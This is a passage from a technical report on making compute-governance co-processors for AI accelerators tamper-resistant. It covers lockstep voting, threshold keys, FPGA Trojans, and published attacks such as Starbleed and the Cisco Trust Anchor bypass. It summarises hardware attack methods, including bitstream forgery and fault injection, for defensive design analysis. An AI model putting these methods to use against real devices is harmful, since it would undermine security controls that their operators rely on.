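4. To correct an error, the assist unit interrupts all three cores. They write out the contents of their registers through the voter, so that only the majority's values reach the protected memory.
5. The assist unit resets the cores to clear any errors still hidden inside them.
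6. The cores reload the saved values and resume at the instruction where they stopped.

Software can postpone the repair until an urgent task has finished, because the two healthy cores can continue as a pair.

The 2016 design took 1,832 clock cycles to recover with its cache on (less than 2 microseconds at 1 GHz) and 2,391 with it off. *The Arm Triple Core Lock-Step (TCLS) Processor* (Iturbe, Venu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later version took 2,351 cycles, or just under 8 microseconds at the 300 MHz its designers assumed. That version also monitors some signals inside the cores. When these show where an error started, the processor can repair just the affected registers, which takes fewer than 400 cycles.

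### What the third core costs

The assist unit takes up 18% as much area as one Cortex-R5 core, so three cores and the unit need about 3.2 times the area of a single core. The caches and other memory don't need to be tripled, because an error-correcting code protects them. In 2019, Iturbe and colleagues compared complete chip layouts for a telecom satellite:

| | One radiation-hardened core | Three ordinary cores | Three ordinary cores, hardened assist unit |
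|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum clock speed | 360 MHz | 314 MHz | 311 MHz |
| Power, core only | 491 mW | 530 mW | 553 mW |
| Power, including memory | 722 mW | 759 mW | 782 mW |
| Area, core only | 2.86 mm² | 3.64 mm² | 3.80 mm² |
| Area, including memory | 12.14 mm² | 12.92 mm² | 13.08 mm² |

These overheads look small partly because the baseline uses radiation-hardened circuits, which have larger cells with redundant parts. A data centre does not need such circuits, and compared with one ordinary core, the overhead of using three would be considerably higher than the table suggests.

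Tripling a small processor that only holds keys and checks licences would add little to the cost of an accelerator. It matters more if the processor also rechecks the accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne's target for that job is 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, so three copies would need about 1.6%. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, that would use up most of the 1–2% cost increase they consider tolerable in ordinary conditions.

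All three Arm cores sit on one chip, whereas flexHEG's proposal involves separate chips from different makers. The 2019 article mentions two satellite computers closer to that arrangement. Japan's INDEX satellite used three off-the-shelf Hitachi microcontrollers with a voter on an FPGA, and took up to 2 seconds to recover from an error. Maxwell Technologies sold a board with three PowerPC chips and a voter on a radiation-tolerant FPGA, which recovered in about a millisecond. Both delays would be acceptable for checking a licence, but would be a problem for a processor that approves every block of data before the accelerator may use it.

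### How well it handles accidental errors

Iturbe and colleagues looked for the vulnerable parts of a Cortex-R5 by simulating the two-core version running seven programs typical of car electronics. They ran more than a million trials per program, flipping one stored bit in each trial. At most 5.6% of the flips produced a wrong output. Up to 14.7% left an error in the core's registers that had not reached the outputs when the program ended. Errors that reached the outputs took 683 cycles on average to do so, and some took tens of thousands.

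A voter that compares only outputs can miss a corrupted core for some time. If a second core is corrupted in the meantime, the two may outvote the healthy one. The remedy is to run the repair procedure at regular intervals, even when nothing seems wrong.

The researchers repeated the trials on the three-core design. No single flip inside a core caused a system error. About 2% of flips in the assist unit made it misbehave and eventually sent the processor into its safe state. Only 115 storage elements remained critical, compared with more than 7,800 potentially vulnerable ones in a single core. Iturbe and colleagues caution that real radiation can flip several bits at once, which they did not simulate. They also tested the recovery procedure on a prototype, a complete satellite computer that ran at 100 MHz on one large FPGA. These results are good evidence that voting handles isolated accidental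 faults, but none of the trials involved an attacker.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each of three processors gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three are wrong is *p*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *p* is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, so the trio fails about a thirtieth as often as a single processor. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate, because two faulty processors may give different wrong answers, and the device can then detect the problem and stop. Voting helps only while *p* is below one half, and above that the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single processor.

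The chance of a wrong the vote rises considerably with common-cause failures, in which a single event or flaw, such as a power surge or a bug in a program that all the processors run, makes several copies fail together. Suppose that *p* is still 0.01 but 10% of failures hit all three processors at once. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.001, and each processor's chance of failing independently is 0.009. The chance that at least two processors fail independently is 3(0.009)² − 2(0.009)³, or about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the figure without shared failures.

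Shared failures now account for about 80% of the risk, and adding processors would not reduce them. Even a hundred processors could not bring the total risk below 0.001. Once a design has three processors, removing what they have in common reduces the risk more than adding a fourth.

### Why an attacker is different from a random fault

An attacker will deliberately look for common causes of failure. Three cores that share a power supply may all malfunction when someone disturbs that supply. If they skip the same check at the same moment, they will produce the same wrong answer, and the voter will not detect the fault.

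An attacker can also keep trying. If one attempt has a 0.0003 chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the device locks itself after repeated errors. An attacker also works to increase *p*, which reliability engineers can treat as a property of the hardware and its environment.

In 2017, Wiersma and Pareja tested whether safety mechanisms in cars also stop deliberately injected faults. They tested two modern microcontrollers rated ASIL-D, the highest level in the ISO 26262 standard for road vehicles. According to the abstract of their talk, *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security* (InfoconDB), chips with this rating mostly rely on lockstep cores, which people commonly assumed would prevent fault injection.

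Wiersma and Pareja first measured how the chips responded to faults in an artificial test. They then tried a more realistic attack on the debugging interfaces, which engineers use to inspect a chip's contents. In both cases the safety mechanisms did not protect the chips adequately. The attacks required physical access, and each setup took about a week to prepare. Once the attacker had found the right settings, repeating an attack took less than an hour. The researchers point out that firmware or keys obtained this way could help someone prepare a remote attack on other vehicles.

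The attack took about a week of one-off work, then less than an hour per device. At one hour each, a thousand technicians working eight-hour days could attack 100,000 similar devices in less than 13 working days. An enforcement co-processor would be harder to reach, because an attacker would first have to get through its enclosure. But the result shows that a high safety rating is not evidence of resistance to attack. Lockstep may also leave important circuits unprotected. If the lock on a debugging port is outside the duplicated cores, comparing those cores will not reveal that someone has unlocked the port.

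An attacker can also target the comparison circuit. *SYNFI* (2022) analyzed the two-core lockstep in the OpenTitan security chip using its circuit design, not attacks on finished chips. It assumed that an attacker had already changed an instruction address in the main core, and found that one further fault in the comparison circuit could suppress the alarm. A successful attack would need two faults, but neither would have to hit the second core.

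A majority voter is more exposed than an alarm, because the final answer passes through it. If three processors vote on whether an accelerator may run and the result travels along one wire, an attacker who controls that wire does not need to compromise any processor. The device is only as hard to defeat as the easiest of three attacks: corrupting two processors, disturbing all three through something they share, or taking over the voter. A designer could triple the voter too, but something eventually has to turn three signals into one action. One proposed alternative is to distribute the off-switch over thousands of small blocks inside the accelerator, with no central voter.

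Error detection has a similar limitation. The code that protects the Arm processor's memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It uses no secret, so an attacker who can write to the memory can replace both the data and the check bits with a matching set. The flexHEG question about voting FPGAs also mentions error detection, but ordinary codes protect only against accidental errors. To detect deliberate changes, the processor needs a cryptographic check that depends on a key the attacker doesn't have.

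### Making the copies different

The main defence against common causes is diversity, or making the copies different enough that one event or flaw is unlikely to defeat them all. Diversity can take several forms, each of which deals with a different threat.

Delaying one core relative to the other is the cheapest option. In Arm's two-core design, one core runs two clock cycles ahead of the other, so a brief disturbance to the clock affects them at different points in the program. This works well against accidental faults but less well against an attacker, because the delay is fixed and public. Someone with precise enough equipment could disturb the chip twice, two cycles apart, to affect both cores at the same point in the program.

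Physical layout can also reduce the chance that one particle or laser pulse will affect two cores in the same way. Iturbe and colleagues gave each of their three cores its own clock wiring, and planned to space the cores apart on the chip and turn them in different directions. The cores still share a design and a factory, so a backdoor or bug in one would be in all three.

Using different processor designs reduces that risk. Kasap, Wächter and colleagues proposed combining two Arm cores with a MicroBlaze, a processor loaded into the programmable part of the same chip that doesn't share the Arm cores' design flaws. But the two Arm cores can still outvote the MicroBlaze, and one company supplies the whole chip. Infineon sells a car microcontroller with what it calls "Diverse Lockstep", so some form of diversity is already on the market.

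Using processors from different makers is the form of diversity that matters most for flexHEG, because it addresses the fear of a backdoor. However, processors of different designs take different numbers of cycles to do the same work, so a voter cannot compare them on every cycle and must wait until each has finished a step to compare the results. Having several factories manufacture one open design avoids this problem. It protects against a factory that secretly alters the circuit, but not against a flaw in the design itself. Neither approach helps if all the processors run the same faulty program.

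Voting also doesn't protect secrets. If three processors each hold a copy of the device's signing key, a thief needs to break into only one of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the key, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. Random numbers are also a problem, because processors that generate their own will disagree, and sharing one source makes them all depend on it.

### Myst, a secure device made of untrusted chips

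*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, a prototype that addresses the problems of secrecy and random numbers. Its design draws on fault-tolerant systems such as the Boeing 777's flight computer, in which three processors repeat each computation and vote. But each chip in Myst has only a share of the secret key, so no chip ever holds the whole key.

Myst is a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, 60 on each side. The chips form 40 groups of three, and each chip in a group comes from a different manufacturer. An FPGA passes messages between the chips. Nobody has to trust the FPGA, because the chips sign their messages and can encrypt them.

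To create a key, each chip in a group chooses a random secret and calculates a public value from it. The chips exchange hashes of their public values before revealing the values, so a malicious chip can't wait to see the others' values and then choose its own to control the result. The group's public key is the sum of the public values, and its private key is the sum of the secrets, which the chips never add together. To decrypt or sign something, each chip does part of the calculation with its own secret. The private key remains secret as long as one chip in the group is honest, even if the other two and the FPGA are working together.

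If each chip has an independent probability *e* of being compromised, a group of *k* chips protects its secret with probability 1 − *e*^*k*. With *e* = 0.1 and three chips, that is 99.9%. Like the voting formula, this calculation depends on independence. Mavroudis and colleagues also acknowledge that buyers of ready-made chips cannot easily estimate *e*.

The extra security adds little delay. A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517, and neither time grew noticeably as the researchers increased the group from one chip to ten. Creating a key took a group of three about 0.3 seconds longer than a single chip. All 40 groups together performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second.

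One group could therefore produce about two signatures per second, which should be plenty for a device that occasionally signs a report about its accelerator. Smart cards are far too slow to recheck an accelerator's calculations, and Myst's method works only for particular cryptographic operations. In a flexHEG device, a Myst-like group could hold the keys while faster processors did the checking. But the group would sign any false report it accepted from them, so it would also need a reliable way to check where its inputs came from.

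The Myst prototype also relies on trusted software and a trusted operator, who chooses the chips and sets up the groups. Those assumptions suit a bank that wants to protect its own keys. In an enforcement device the owner may be the attacker, so several governments would have to carry out the setup together or inspect it. A thief who takes over an authorised computer can't extract a key from Myst but can still use it to sign data.

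### How many processors have to agree

Myst's groups require all three chips to take part, so any one chip can stop its group by not taking part. A dishonest manufacturer could stop all 40 groups, since each contains one of its chips. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this risk because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks secrets. The sabotage risk that Petrie and colleagues raised is harder to accept in the flexHEG proposal, because a rival state might want to stop the accelerators.

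Whether one bad processor could do this depends mainly on the voting rule. Suppose a device has *n* processors and the accelerator runs only if at least *k* approve. As with governments signing an update, an attacker needs *k* processors to bypass the rules and *n* − *k* + 1 to block legitimate work. The table also gives the probability of each outcome if every processor has an independent 10% chance of being compromised and all compromised processors work together.

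| Rule | Processors needed for bypass | Processors needed for sabotage | Chance of bypass | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The number of bad processors needed to approve a forbidden run and the number needed to block a permitted one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of processors. For a given *n*, a rule that makes bypass harder therefore makes sabotage easier, and only adding processors can improve protection against both. With three processors, requiring all of them to agree protects very well against bypass but makes sabotage almost three times as likely as with a single processor. If only two must agree, one bad processor can neither approve a forbidden run nor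 block a permitted one.

So the flexHEG concern is correct for a three-of-three vote but mostly wrong for a two-of-three vote. One bad processor could still cause trouble without winning the vote, by short-circuiting a shared power supply or flooding a shared connection with messages. If any single processor can trigger the enclosure's self-destruct mechanism, it can destroy the accelerator whatever the others decide. Each processor therefore needs its own power and connections, and no single processor should be able to trigger the self-destruct mechanism.

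A saboteur who controls one processor could also make it disagree constantly. In Arm's design, every disagreement triggers a repair that interrupts all three cores. To prevent endless repairs, software can set a maximum number of attempts, after which the processor carries on with two cores and signals that it needs replacing. The accelerator could then keep running, but both remaining cores would have to agree, so a fault in either would stop it unless someone had already replaced the bad processor.

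For a treaty, it also matters who makes the processors. Suppose two rival states and a neutral country each supply one. Under a two-of-three rule, neither rival could bypass the rules or shut down the other's data centres without help from another supplier. If one rival's ally made the third processor instead, the two allies could do both. A three-of-three rule would stop the allies from approving a forbidden run, but it would give every supplier a veto over everyone's accelerators.

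A device could set different voting thresholds for different actions. It could require two of three processors to let the accelerator run and all three to sign a report that the owner has complied with a treaty. A false report would then need three compromised processors. One bad processor could block a true report by withholding its signature, but inspectors could investigate why it was missing while the accelerator kept working.

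## FPGAs as security anchors

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of logic cells, called the fabric, with no assigned function. Each cell's main component is a lookup table, a tiny memory that holds the output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs stores four bits. Loading it with 0, 0, 0, 1 makes it an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and loading it with 0, 1, 1, 1 makes it an OR gate. A table with *k* inputs stores 2^*k* bits and can perform any of 2^(2^*k*) functions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the six-input tables common in large chips. Flip-flops beside the tables each hold one bit between clock cycles, and programmable wiring joins the cells into a circuit.

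The configuration memory holds the bits that set the tables and the wiring. In most FPGAs it loses its contents without power, so the chip must reload its bitstream from a separate memory chip each time it starts. A circuit called the configuration engine loads the bitstream, and can also decrypt it and check that it is authentic if the designer has turned those functions on. The engine is fixed hardware, so nobody can reprogram it after manufacture.

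### Why FPGAs appeal to flexHEG's designers

An FPGA would let governments change the checking circuit as well as the software that runs on it. Petrie and colleagues saw other advantages in its public configuration, its uniform structure and a layout that the factory can't predict when it makes the chip.

Publishing a bitstream doesn't make it readable, however. Xilinx, now part of AMD, documents the header of its bitstreams but not the encoding of the fabric. Outsiders have worked out parts of the encoding, and *Patching FPGAs* (2024) cites Project X-Ray's documentation of them. Without documentation of the encoding, an auditor can read the published circuit design but has to trust the vendor's software to translate it faithfully into a bitstream.

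Publishing the design also weakens the advantage over the factory, because a factory that makes the next batch of chips knows where the critical logic will sit. The device's designers could buy all the chips before finalising the layout, or give each device its own randomly chosen layout after manufacture. With random layouts, auditors would need a way to confirm that thousands of different bitstreams all implement the same circuit.

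### Trojans that don't need to know the design

Steve Trimberger argued in 2007 that a factory was unlikely to tamper usefully with an FPGA, because the factory doesn't know the final design, users can triplicate critical functions, and the vendor can test the security features exhaustively and dismantle a sample of chips. Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues examined this threat in *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices* (2014), which they believed was the first analysis of Trojans in FPGA hardware. Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues replied to Trimberger in an expanded version, *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks* (2016).

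Their main point is that many Trojans do not depend on the user's design. Every FPGA of a given model has the same clock circuits, input/output blocks and decryption circuit in the same places. A Trojan in the clock manager could count to a preset number and then speed up the clock until the user's circuit fails. One in an input/output block could cause a short circuit. Another could copy the decryption key and leak it through tiny variations in power use, while the chip passed every functional test. The special blocks also stand out against the regular fabric, which makes them easier for an attacker to find.

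A factory can also target the fabric without knowing the design. A Trojan might activate when nearby lookup tables happen to hold a certain pattern. Each Trojan is unlikely to activate, but the factory could scatter many across the chip.

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues found no complete method for detecting malicious circuits. Layers of metal wiring obscure the transistors from imaging equipment, and stripping the layers away may destroy the chip. Dismantling a sample of chips also can't establish with certainty that the rest are safe. Testing every combination of cells would take far too long, so they propose testing small clusters with random configurations, then gradually larger ones. They would also measure the chip's power use, since a hidden counter draws some power even before it does harm.

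For Trojans that escape detection, they propose a cheaper form of triple redundancy. Two copies of a circuit run all the time while a comparator checks their outputs. A mismatch switches on a third copy, which identifies the faulty one. The researchers estimated the overhead by mapping a simple 32-bit processor onto an Altera Cyclone IV FPGA:

| | One copy | Three copies, always on | Two copies, third on standby |
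|---|---|---|---|
| Logic elements | 2,082 | 7,221 | 7,244 |
| Power | 29.0 mW | 89.7 mW | 48.5 mW |
| Longest delay | 18.0 ns | 19.7 ns | 19.7 ns |

The standby design saves almost half the power of full triplication but no space. Several circuits can share a spare copy to save space, but this gives less protection if two of them fail at the same time.

Identical copies could still activate identical Trojans at the same moment. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues therefore build each copy differently, regrouping its logic so that the lookup tables and wiring change while the function stays the same. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) describes a related defence that switches between at least two versions of a circuit during operation. Varied copies are a good defence against Trojans in the fabric, but the 2016 results measure only their overhead. The claim that two variants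 would almost never activate the same Trojan is based on reasoning rather than trials.

Varied copies don't help if the Trojan is in something they share, such as the clock manager or the configuration engine, and they don't stop leaks. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) likewise notes that majority voting catches wrong answers but not stolen information. The comparator could also contain a Trojan. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues suggest testing the comparator exhaustively because it is small, but a Trojan that waits for a long sequence of events could pass a test of every individual input.

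The analysis also assumes that the attacker is the factory and that the user wants the chip to work as designed. The owner of an enforcement co-processor may want the opposite, and could change the bitstream without altering the silicon.

### Cisco's Trust Anchor module

Cisco introduced its Trust Anchor module in 2013 to ensure that its network equipment starts only with genuine software. In many products, an FPGA was the root of trust. On the ASR 1001-X router, the FPGA supplied the main processor's first piece of start-up code and checked the next piece. If the check failed, the FPGA reset the processor after about 100 seconds.

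*Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could permanently disable this protection. The FPGA, a Xilinx Spartan-6, could not authenticate the bitstream it loaded from a memory chip. The router's operating system could rewrite that chip, and neither the update program nor its driver checked whether the new bitstream was genuine. An attacker needed full administrative control of the operating system, but the researchers also found a separate flaw that gave a logged-in remote user that control, so the whole attack could work over a network.

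The attack required little knowledge of the circuit. The FPGA stopped the router by sending a reset signal through one of its pins. The researchers altered that pin's behaviour without reconstructing the FPGA's logic, which they considered infeasible. They changed 15 bytes of the bitstream and corrected the checksums. The altered bitstream also blocked later updates to the FPGA's memory.

Cisco (2019) acknowledged the flaw in an advisory that lists well over 100 affected routers, switches, firewalls and components. It attributed the problem to an improper check in the code that manages FPGA updates, offered no workaround, and promised software fixes. Kataria and colleagues welcomed the fixes as a first step but argued that a proper repair would need new hardware, because software fixes would leave the root of trust rewritable. Networking equipment of this kind can stay in service for one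 or two decades.

The clearest lesson for an enforcement co-processor is that software under the owner's control must never be able to rewrite the checking circuit. Cisco's FPGA also had to send a signal to stop the router, so blocking that signal left the router running. An accelerator that instead needed repeated, cryptographically signed permission to run would stop if someone blocked its co-processor's signals. Kataria and colleagues also recommend encrypting the signals that leave the FPGA and not relying on one pin to control a reset.

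### Starbleed

Working bitstream authentication would have prevented the attack on Cisco's module. In 2020, Ender, Moradi and Paar showed in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that authentication failed on Xilinx's 7-series chips, which then brought in about 35% of the company's revenue. Their attack, Starbleed, let them read an encrypted bitstream and create altered ones that the chip accepted as genuine. It also partly worked on the older Virtex-6.

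The attacker needs the encrypted bitstream and access to one of the chip's configuration interfaces, but no laboratory equipment. Attackers can sometimes reach the interface over a network, through another chip on the board. Recovering the bitstream of a mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the largest would take about 10 hours. Forging a complete bitstream takes about as long, and making a small alteration takes less time.

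The researchers traced the break to two design mistakes. The configuration engine acted on commands in the bitstream before checking that they were authentic, and the key for that check was inside the encrypted bitstream, so anyone who broke the encryption could also forge the authentication. Both mistakes were in the silicon, so the gap "can only be closed by replacing the chip", as Paar put it in the Horst Goertz Institute for IT Security's *Critical Starbleed vulnerability in FPGA chips identified*. Xilinx confirmed the vulnerability within a day of the researchers' report in September 2019 and agreed that it could not be patched in existing chips.

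The attack would be fast enough to threaten a whole fleet. If every device had its own key, a thousand machines, each taking 3.7 hours per device, could forge bitstreams for 100,000 devices in about 15 days. If the maker had used the same key in every device, which Ender and colleagues call a tempting shortcut, the attacker would need to do this only once. The attack would work on a flexHEG device only if the enclosure failed or left the interface exposed.

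Mathematical proof would not necessarily have caught the mistakes. The flaw was visible in Xilinx's public documentation, so a proof that the chip matched its specification would have succeeded. To catch the flaw, engineers would have had to state and test a separate security property, for example that decrypted data can never reach a readable register.

Ender and colleagues suggest moving most of the decryption engine into the fabric, where the maker could replace it after an attack. The chip would first load a small public bitstream containing the engine, which would then decrypt the rest. This shrinks the unpatchable part but doesn't eliminate it, because fixed hardware still has to verify the public bitstream's signature.

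### What newer chips changed

Xilinx redesigned the bitstream protection for its UltraScale and UltraScale+ families. These chips appear to check the bitstream in small blocks as they load it, and Starbleed does not work on them. They can also verify an RSA signature on the bitstream. Verification requires only a public key on the chip, so an attacker who reads that key can't use it to sign a false bitstream.

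*JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sends a chip large numbers of slightly altered bitstreams and checks its registers for unexpected behaviour. The tool automatically rediscovered Starbleed on the older chips. On the newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, it found a way around the RSA check that lets an attacker load a modified bitstream. Like Starbleed, this flaw is in the hardware, so Xilinx's customers can't patch it, but they can block the attack by turning on both encryption and authentication. Some altered bitstreams also made the whole chip unresponsive, which a saboteur could use to disable it.

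That remedy is awkward for flexHEG. A published configuration doesn't need to be secret, so designers would naturally use an unencrypted bitstream with an RSA signature, which is the vulnerable mode. Encryption would require a secret key in each chip. Someone would have to install the key without copying it and prove to the other parties that the encrypted file matches the published design.

AMD's later Versal family moves much of the configuration work into firmware that the chip loads at start-up, so the company can correct more mistakes after sale, but the code that checks this firmware still cannot be changed.

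Other attacks have extracted keys or designs by physical means. Ender, Moradi and Paar's account of earlier work shows that the problem is not limited to one manufacturer:

| Year | Chip | What the attack reached | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xilinx, several families | Bitstream encryption key | Physical access, power measurements, often a modified board |
| 2012 | Actel ProASIC3 | Protected design | Debugging interface |
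| 2014 | Altera | Bitstream encryption | Physical access and side-channel measurements |
| 2017 | Xilinx Kintex-7 | Decrypted bitstream | Expensive optical equipment aimed at the back of the chip |

Researchers have also used laser heating to read keys from a chip's battery-backed memory. *Patching FPGAs* cites a case study of this attack on Xilinx UltraScale chips, so the redesign did not end physical attacks. Xilinx improved its side-channel defences in newer chips, but a state with a laboratory could afford all the equipment in the table.

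### Bits that flip by accident

FPGAs are unusually sensitive to radiation because a particle that flips a bit in their configuration memory changes the circuit, not just a piece of data as in an ordinary processor's memory. The flipped bit might turn an AND gate into something else or disconnect a wire, and the error lasts until something rewrites the bit.

Such upsets are rare in a single chip but common across a large fleet. Suppose a million configuration bits have 50 upsets per billion hours. The mid-sized chip in the Starbleed tests has about 53.5 million bits, so it would have one upset every 43 years. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with three such FPGAs each would have about 19 upsets a day. Most would be harmless, because no design uses every cell and wire.

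Engineers combine several defences. The chip can read back its configuration and compare it with a checksum to detect changes, and it can periodically rewrite the memory from a clean copy (scrubbing). The chip can still produce a wrong output before the repair, so critical designs triplicate the logic and add a voter. *A survey on Dependable Digital Systems using FPGAs* (2021) describes designs that triplicate everything and others that triplicate only the parts whose failure would bring down the system.

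Triplication works much better with scrubbing, which repairs one copy before an upset hits another. If each copy has harmful upsets at a rate *r* and the chip scrubs at intervals of length *T*, two copies will fail in the same interval at a rate of about 3*r*²*T*. With one harmful upset per copy per century, scrubbing once a year gives about 0.0003 of these double failures per year, and scrubbing every hour gives about 0.00000003.

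Checksums and scrubbing do not stop an attacker. The Spartan-6 in Cisco's router could check its configuration with a 22-bit checksum, but Kataria and colleagues calculated the correct values for their altered bitstream. A scrubber can even help an attacker, because it can rewrite the whole circuit. Anyone who replaces the scrubber's clean copy can make it install a malicious design and restore that design after every repair.

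Xilinx also uses triplication in fixed hardware. Its Zynq UltraScale+ chips combine Arm processors with FPGA fabric. A small processor that manages power and monitors the system consists of three copies with a voter. This protects it from random upsets but not from mistakes in the chip's design. In 2019, researchers at the security company F-Secure found that one of the chip's secure start-up modes encrypted the boot software but did not authenticate its header. An attacker could change the address in the header to run unauthorised code. A start-up mode that checks RSA signatures avoids the problem.

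### What programmability costs

Most of an FPGA's area goes to configuration memory and switches rather than the user's logic. In 2007, Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared FPGAs with fixed chips by building the same circuits on both with 90-nanometre technology. Circuits that used only the FPGA's lookup tables and flip-flops took about 35 times as much area as the fixed-chip versions. They were also three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much dynamic power, the power a circuit draws when its signals change. Using the FPGA's ready-made memory and multiplication blocks cut the average area gap to as little as 18 times.

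Later FPGAs have more of these blocks, which suit AI arithmetic. In 2018, Andrew Boutros and colleagues compared FPGA and fixed versions of three circuits for running image-recognition networks. The FPGA versions were about 8.7 times larger and 2.8 to 6.3 times slower.

Those ratios rule out FPGAs for flexHEG's most computationally demanding job, rechecking samples of the accelerator's work. If both of the 2018 ratios apply, an FPGA made with the same technology would need 24 to 55 times the area of a fixed circuit to do the same work. One FPGA that met the target of 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power would then take up 13–29% as much silicon as the accelerator, and three would take up 38–86%. The estimate is crude, but it so far exceeds the 1–2% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable that a better estimate is unlikely to change the conclusion. Checking licences, counting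 operations and approving updates need much less computing power, so an FPGA could do them affordably.

### A small programmable region in a fixed chip

A designer can keep some of the benefits at a lower cost by putting a small area of FPGA fabric inside an otherwise fixed chip. Fixed circuits would handle encryption, signature checks and bulk arithmetic, while the fabric would handle functions that might need to change, such as classifying network traffic.

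The FPGA region has to be small, because moving 2% of a chip's logic into FPGA fabric that needs 35 times the area would make the chip 68% larger. A small processor with replaceable firmware is a cheaper way to change most rules, so the fabric makes sense mainly for checks that must run faster than software can.

Programmable fabric could also help against Trojans. *TPAD* (2015) proposes adding error-checking circuits that report when a chip's outputs are wrong, and making only parts of those circuits programmable. An attacker at the factory would not know exactly how the finished chip would check itself. Limiting the programmable parts avoids the overhead of building the entire chip as an FPGA. However, the factory would still know where all the fixed circuits were, and the fabric would still need a secure way to load its configuration.

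### Testing the three-FPGA idea

Whether three voting FPGAs would suit flexHEG depends heavily on what the three chips have in common.

| Problem | Same model, same layout | Same model, different layouts | Different makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random upset in one chip | Voting masks it | Voting masks it | Voting masks it |
| A Trojan in the fabric | May activate in all three | Unlikely to activate in two at once | Attacker must compromise two products |
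| A Trojan in the clock or input/output blocks | Can affect all three | Can affect all three | Attacker must compromise two products |
| A flaw in the configuration engine | Defeats all three | Defeats all three | Attacker needs flaws in two products |
| A mistake in the published checking logic | Defeats all three | Defeats all three | Defeats all three |

Three identical FPGAs share a maker, a bitstream format and a decryption circuit. If the device had used 7-series chips, Starbleed would have defeated all three, and the voter would have received matching answers from forged circuits. Error detection would not have helped, because the attacker could create valid authentication codes. Different layouts address only one of the threats in the table, though it is the one Petrie and colleagues had in mind when they suggested FPGAs.

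Buying FPGAs from three makers gives much better protection, but each maker has its own tools and bitstream format, so auditors would have three times as much to learn. FPGA companies also usually outsource manufacturing, so buyers would have to check that the three products did not come from the same factory.

Even three different FPGAs need something to decide which bitstreams they may load. Their built-in engines can do this, but they are fixed circuits that outsiders can't inspect and whose flaws nobody can repair. A small, openly designed fixed chip could instead check every bitstream before an FPGA receives it, with the enclosure protecting the connection between them. This design is consistent with Kataria and colleagues' call for a "verifiably immutable root of trust". The FPGAs could then run rules that change, but the device's security would depend first on the fixed chip.

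## OpenTitan, an open-source security chip

OpenTitan is a small fixed chip that acts as a root of trust for a larger machine. It has its own processor, memory and encryption circuits, and it checks that the machine starts only with approved software. Google, the British non-profit lowRISC and their partners published its circuit design, tests and design rules, whereas makers of such chips usually show the design only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenTitan is the fullest public example of a fixed chip that could hold an enforcement co-processor's keys, and Petrie and Aarne suggest it as a base for the guarantee processor.

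OpenTitan is too slow to recheck an accelerator's work, so a faster processor would have to do that part of the job. Its Ibex core runs at about 100 MHz and executes at most one instruction per cycle, which is about 100,000 times slower than Petrie and Aarne's target for rechecking.

### Signed boot and ownership

The first code OpenTitan runs at start-up is in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory builds into the circuit. According to OpenTitan's security overview, the ROM also holds a set of public keys. The ROM code uses one of these keys to check the next piece of software, which can then check the one after it. Cisco's Trust Anchor failed because software could rewrite the first link in its chain of checks. Nobody can rewrite a mask ROM, but this also makes any mistake in it permanent.

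The chip also supports signatures that a quantum computer should be unable to forge. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) calls it the first commercially available open-source root of trust with this feature. The signature scheme, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so supporting SLH-DSA is a sensible precaution for a chip that might have to enforce a treaty for a decade.

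OpenTitan's ownership feature would need to change for use in an enforcement co-processor. OpenTitan distinguishes the "silicon creator", who makes the chip, from the "silicon owner", who can run signed code on it. Google presents ownership transfer as a way to give buyers full control over their updates, but the company that runs the data centre must not have that control. The parties to a treaty would have to hold the owner role jointly, using firmware that checks for *k* valid signatures, and the chip would have to block any later transfer they had not approved.

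### Defences against faults

An attacker who can't forge a signature may try to make the processor skip the check. OpenTitan's core therefore uses two-core lockstep, with a "shadow" core running a few cycles behind the main one, as Ibex's *Security Features* explains. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023) notes that lockstep more than doubles the core's area. To save space, the designers store the data only in the main core's registers, its small working memory, and store check bits for that data in the shadow core's registers.

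Ibex can also insert dummy instructions at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to time a fault precisely or to read secrets from the chip's power use. At most four real instructions run between dummy instructions on the most frequent setting, and at most 32 on the least frequent. Another setting makes each instruction take the same time whatever data it processes.

OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* warn about SIFA, a 2018 attack that can get past redundancy and fault detectors. The attacker learns about a secret from faults that don't change the output, so comparing the outputs of two cores can't reveal them.

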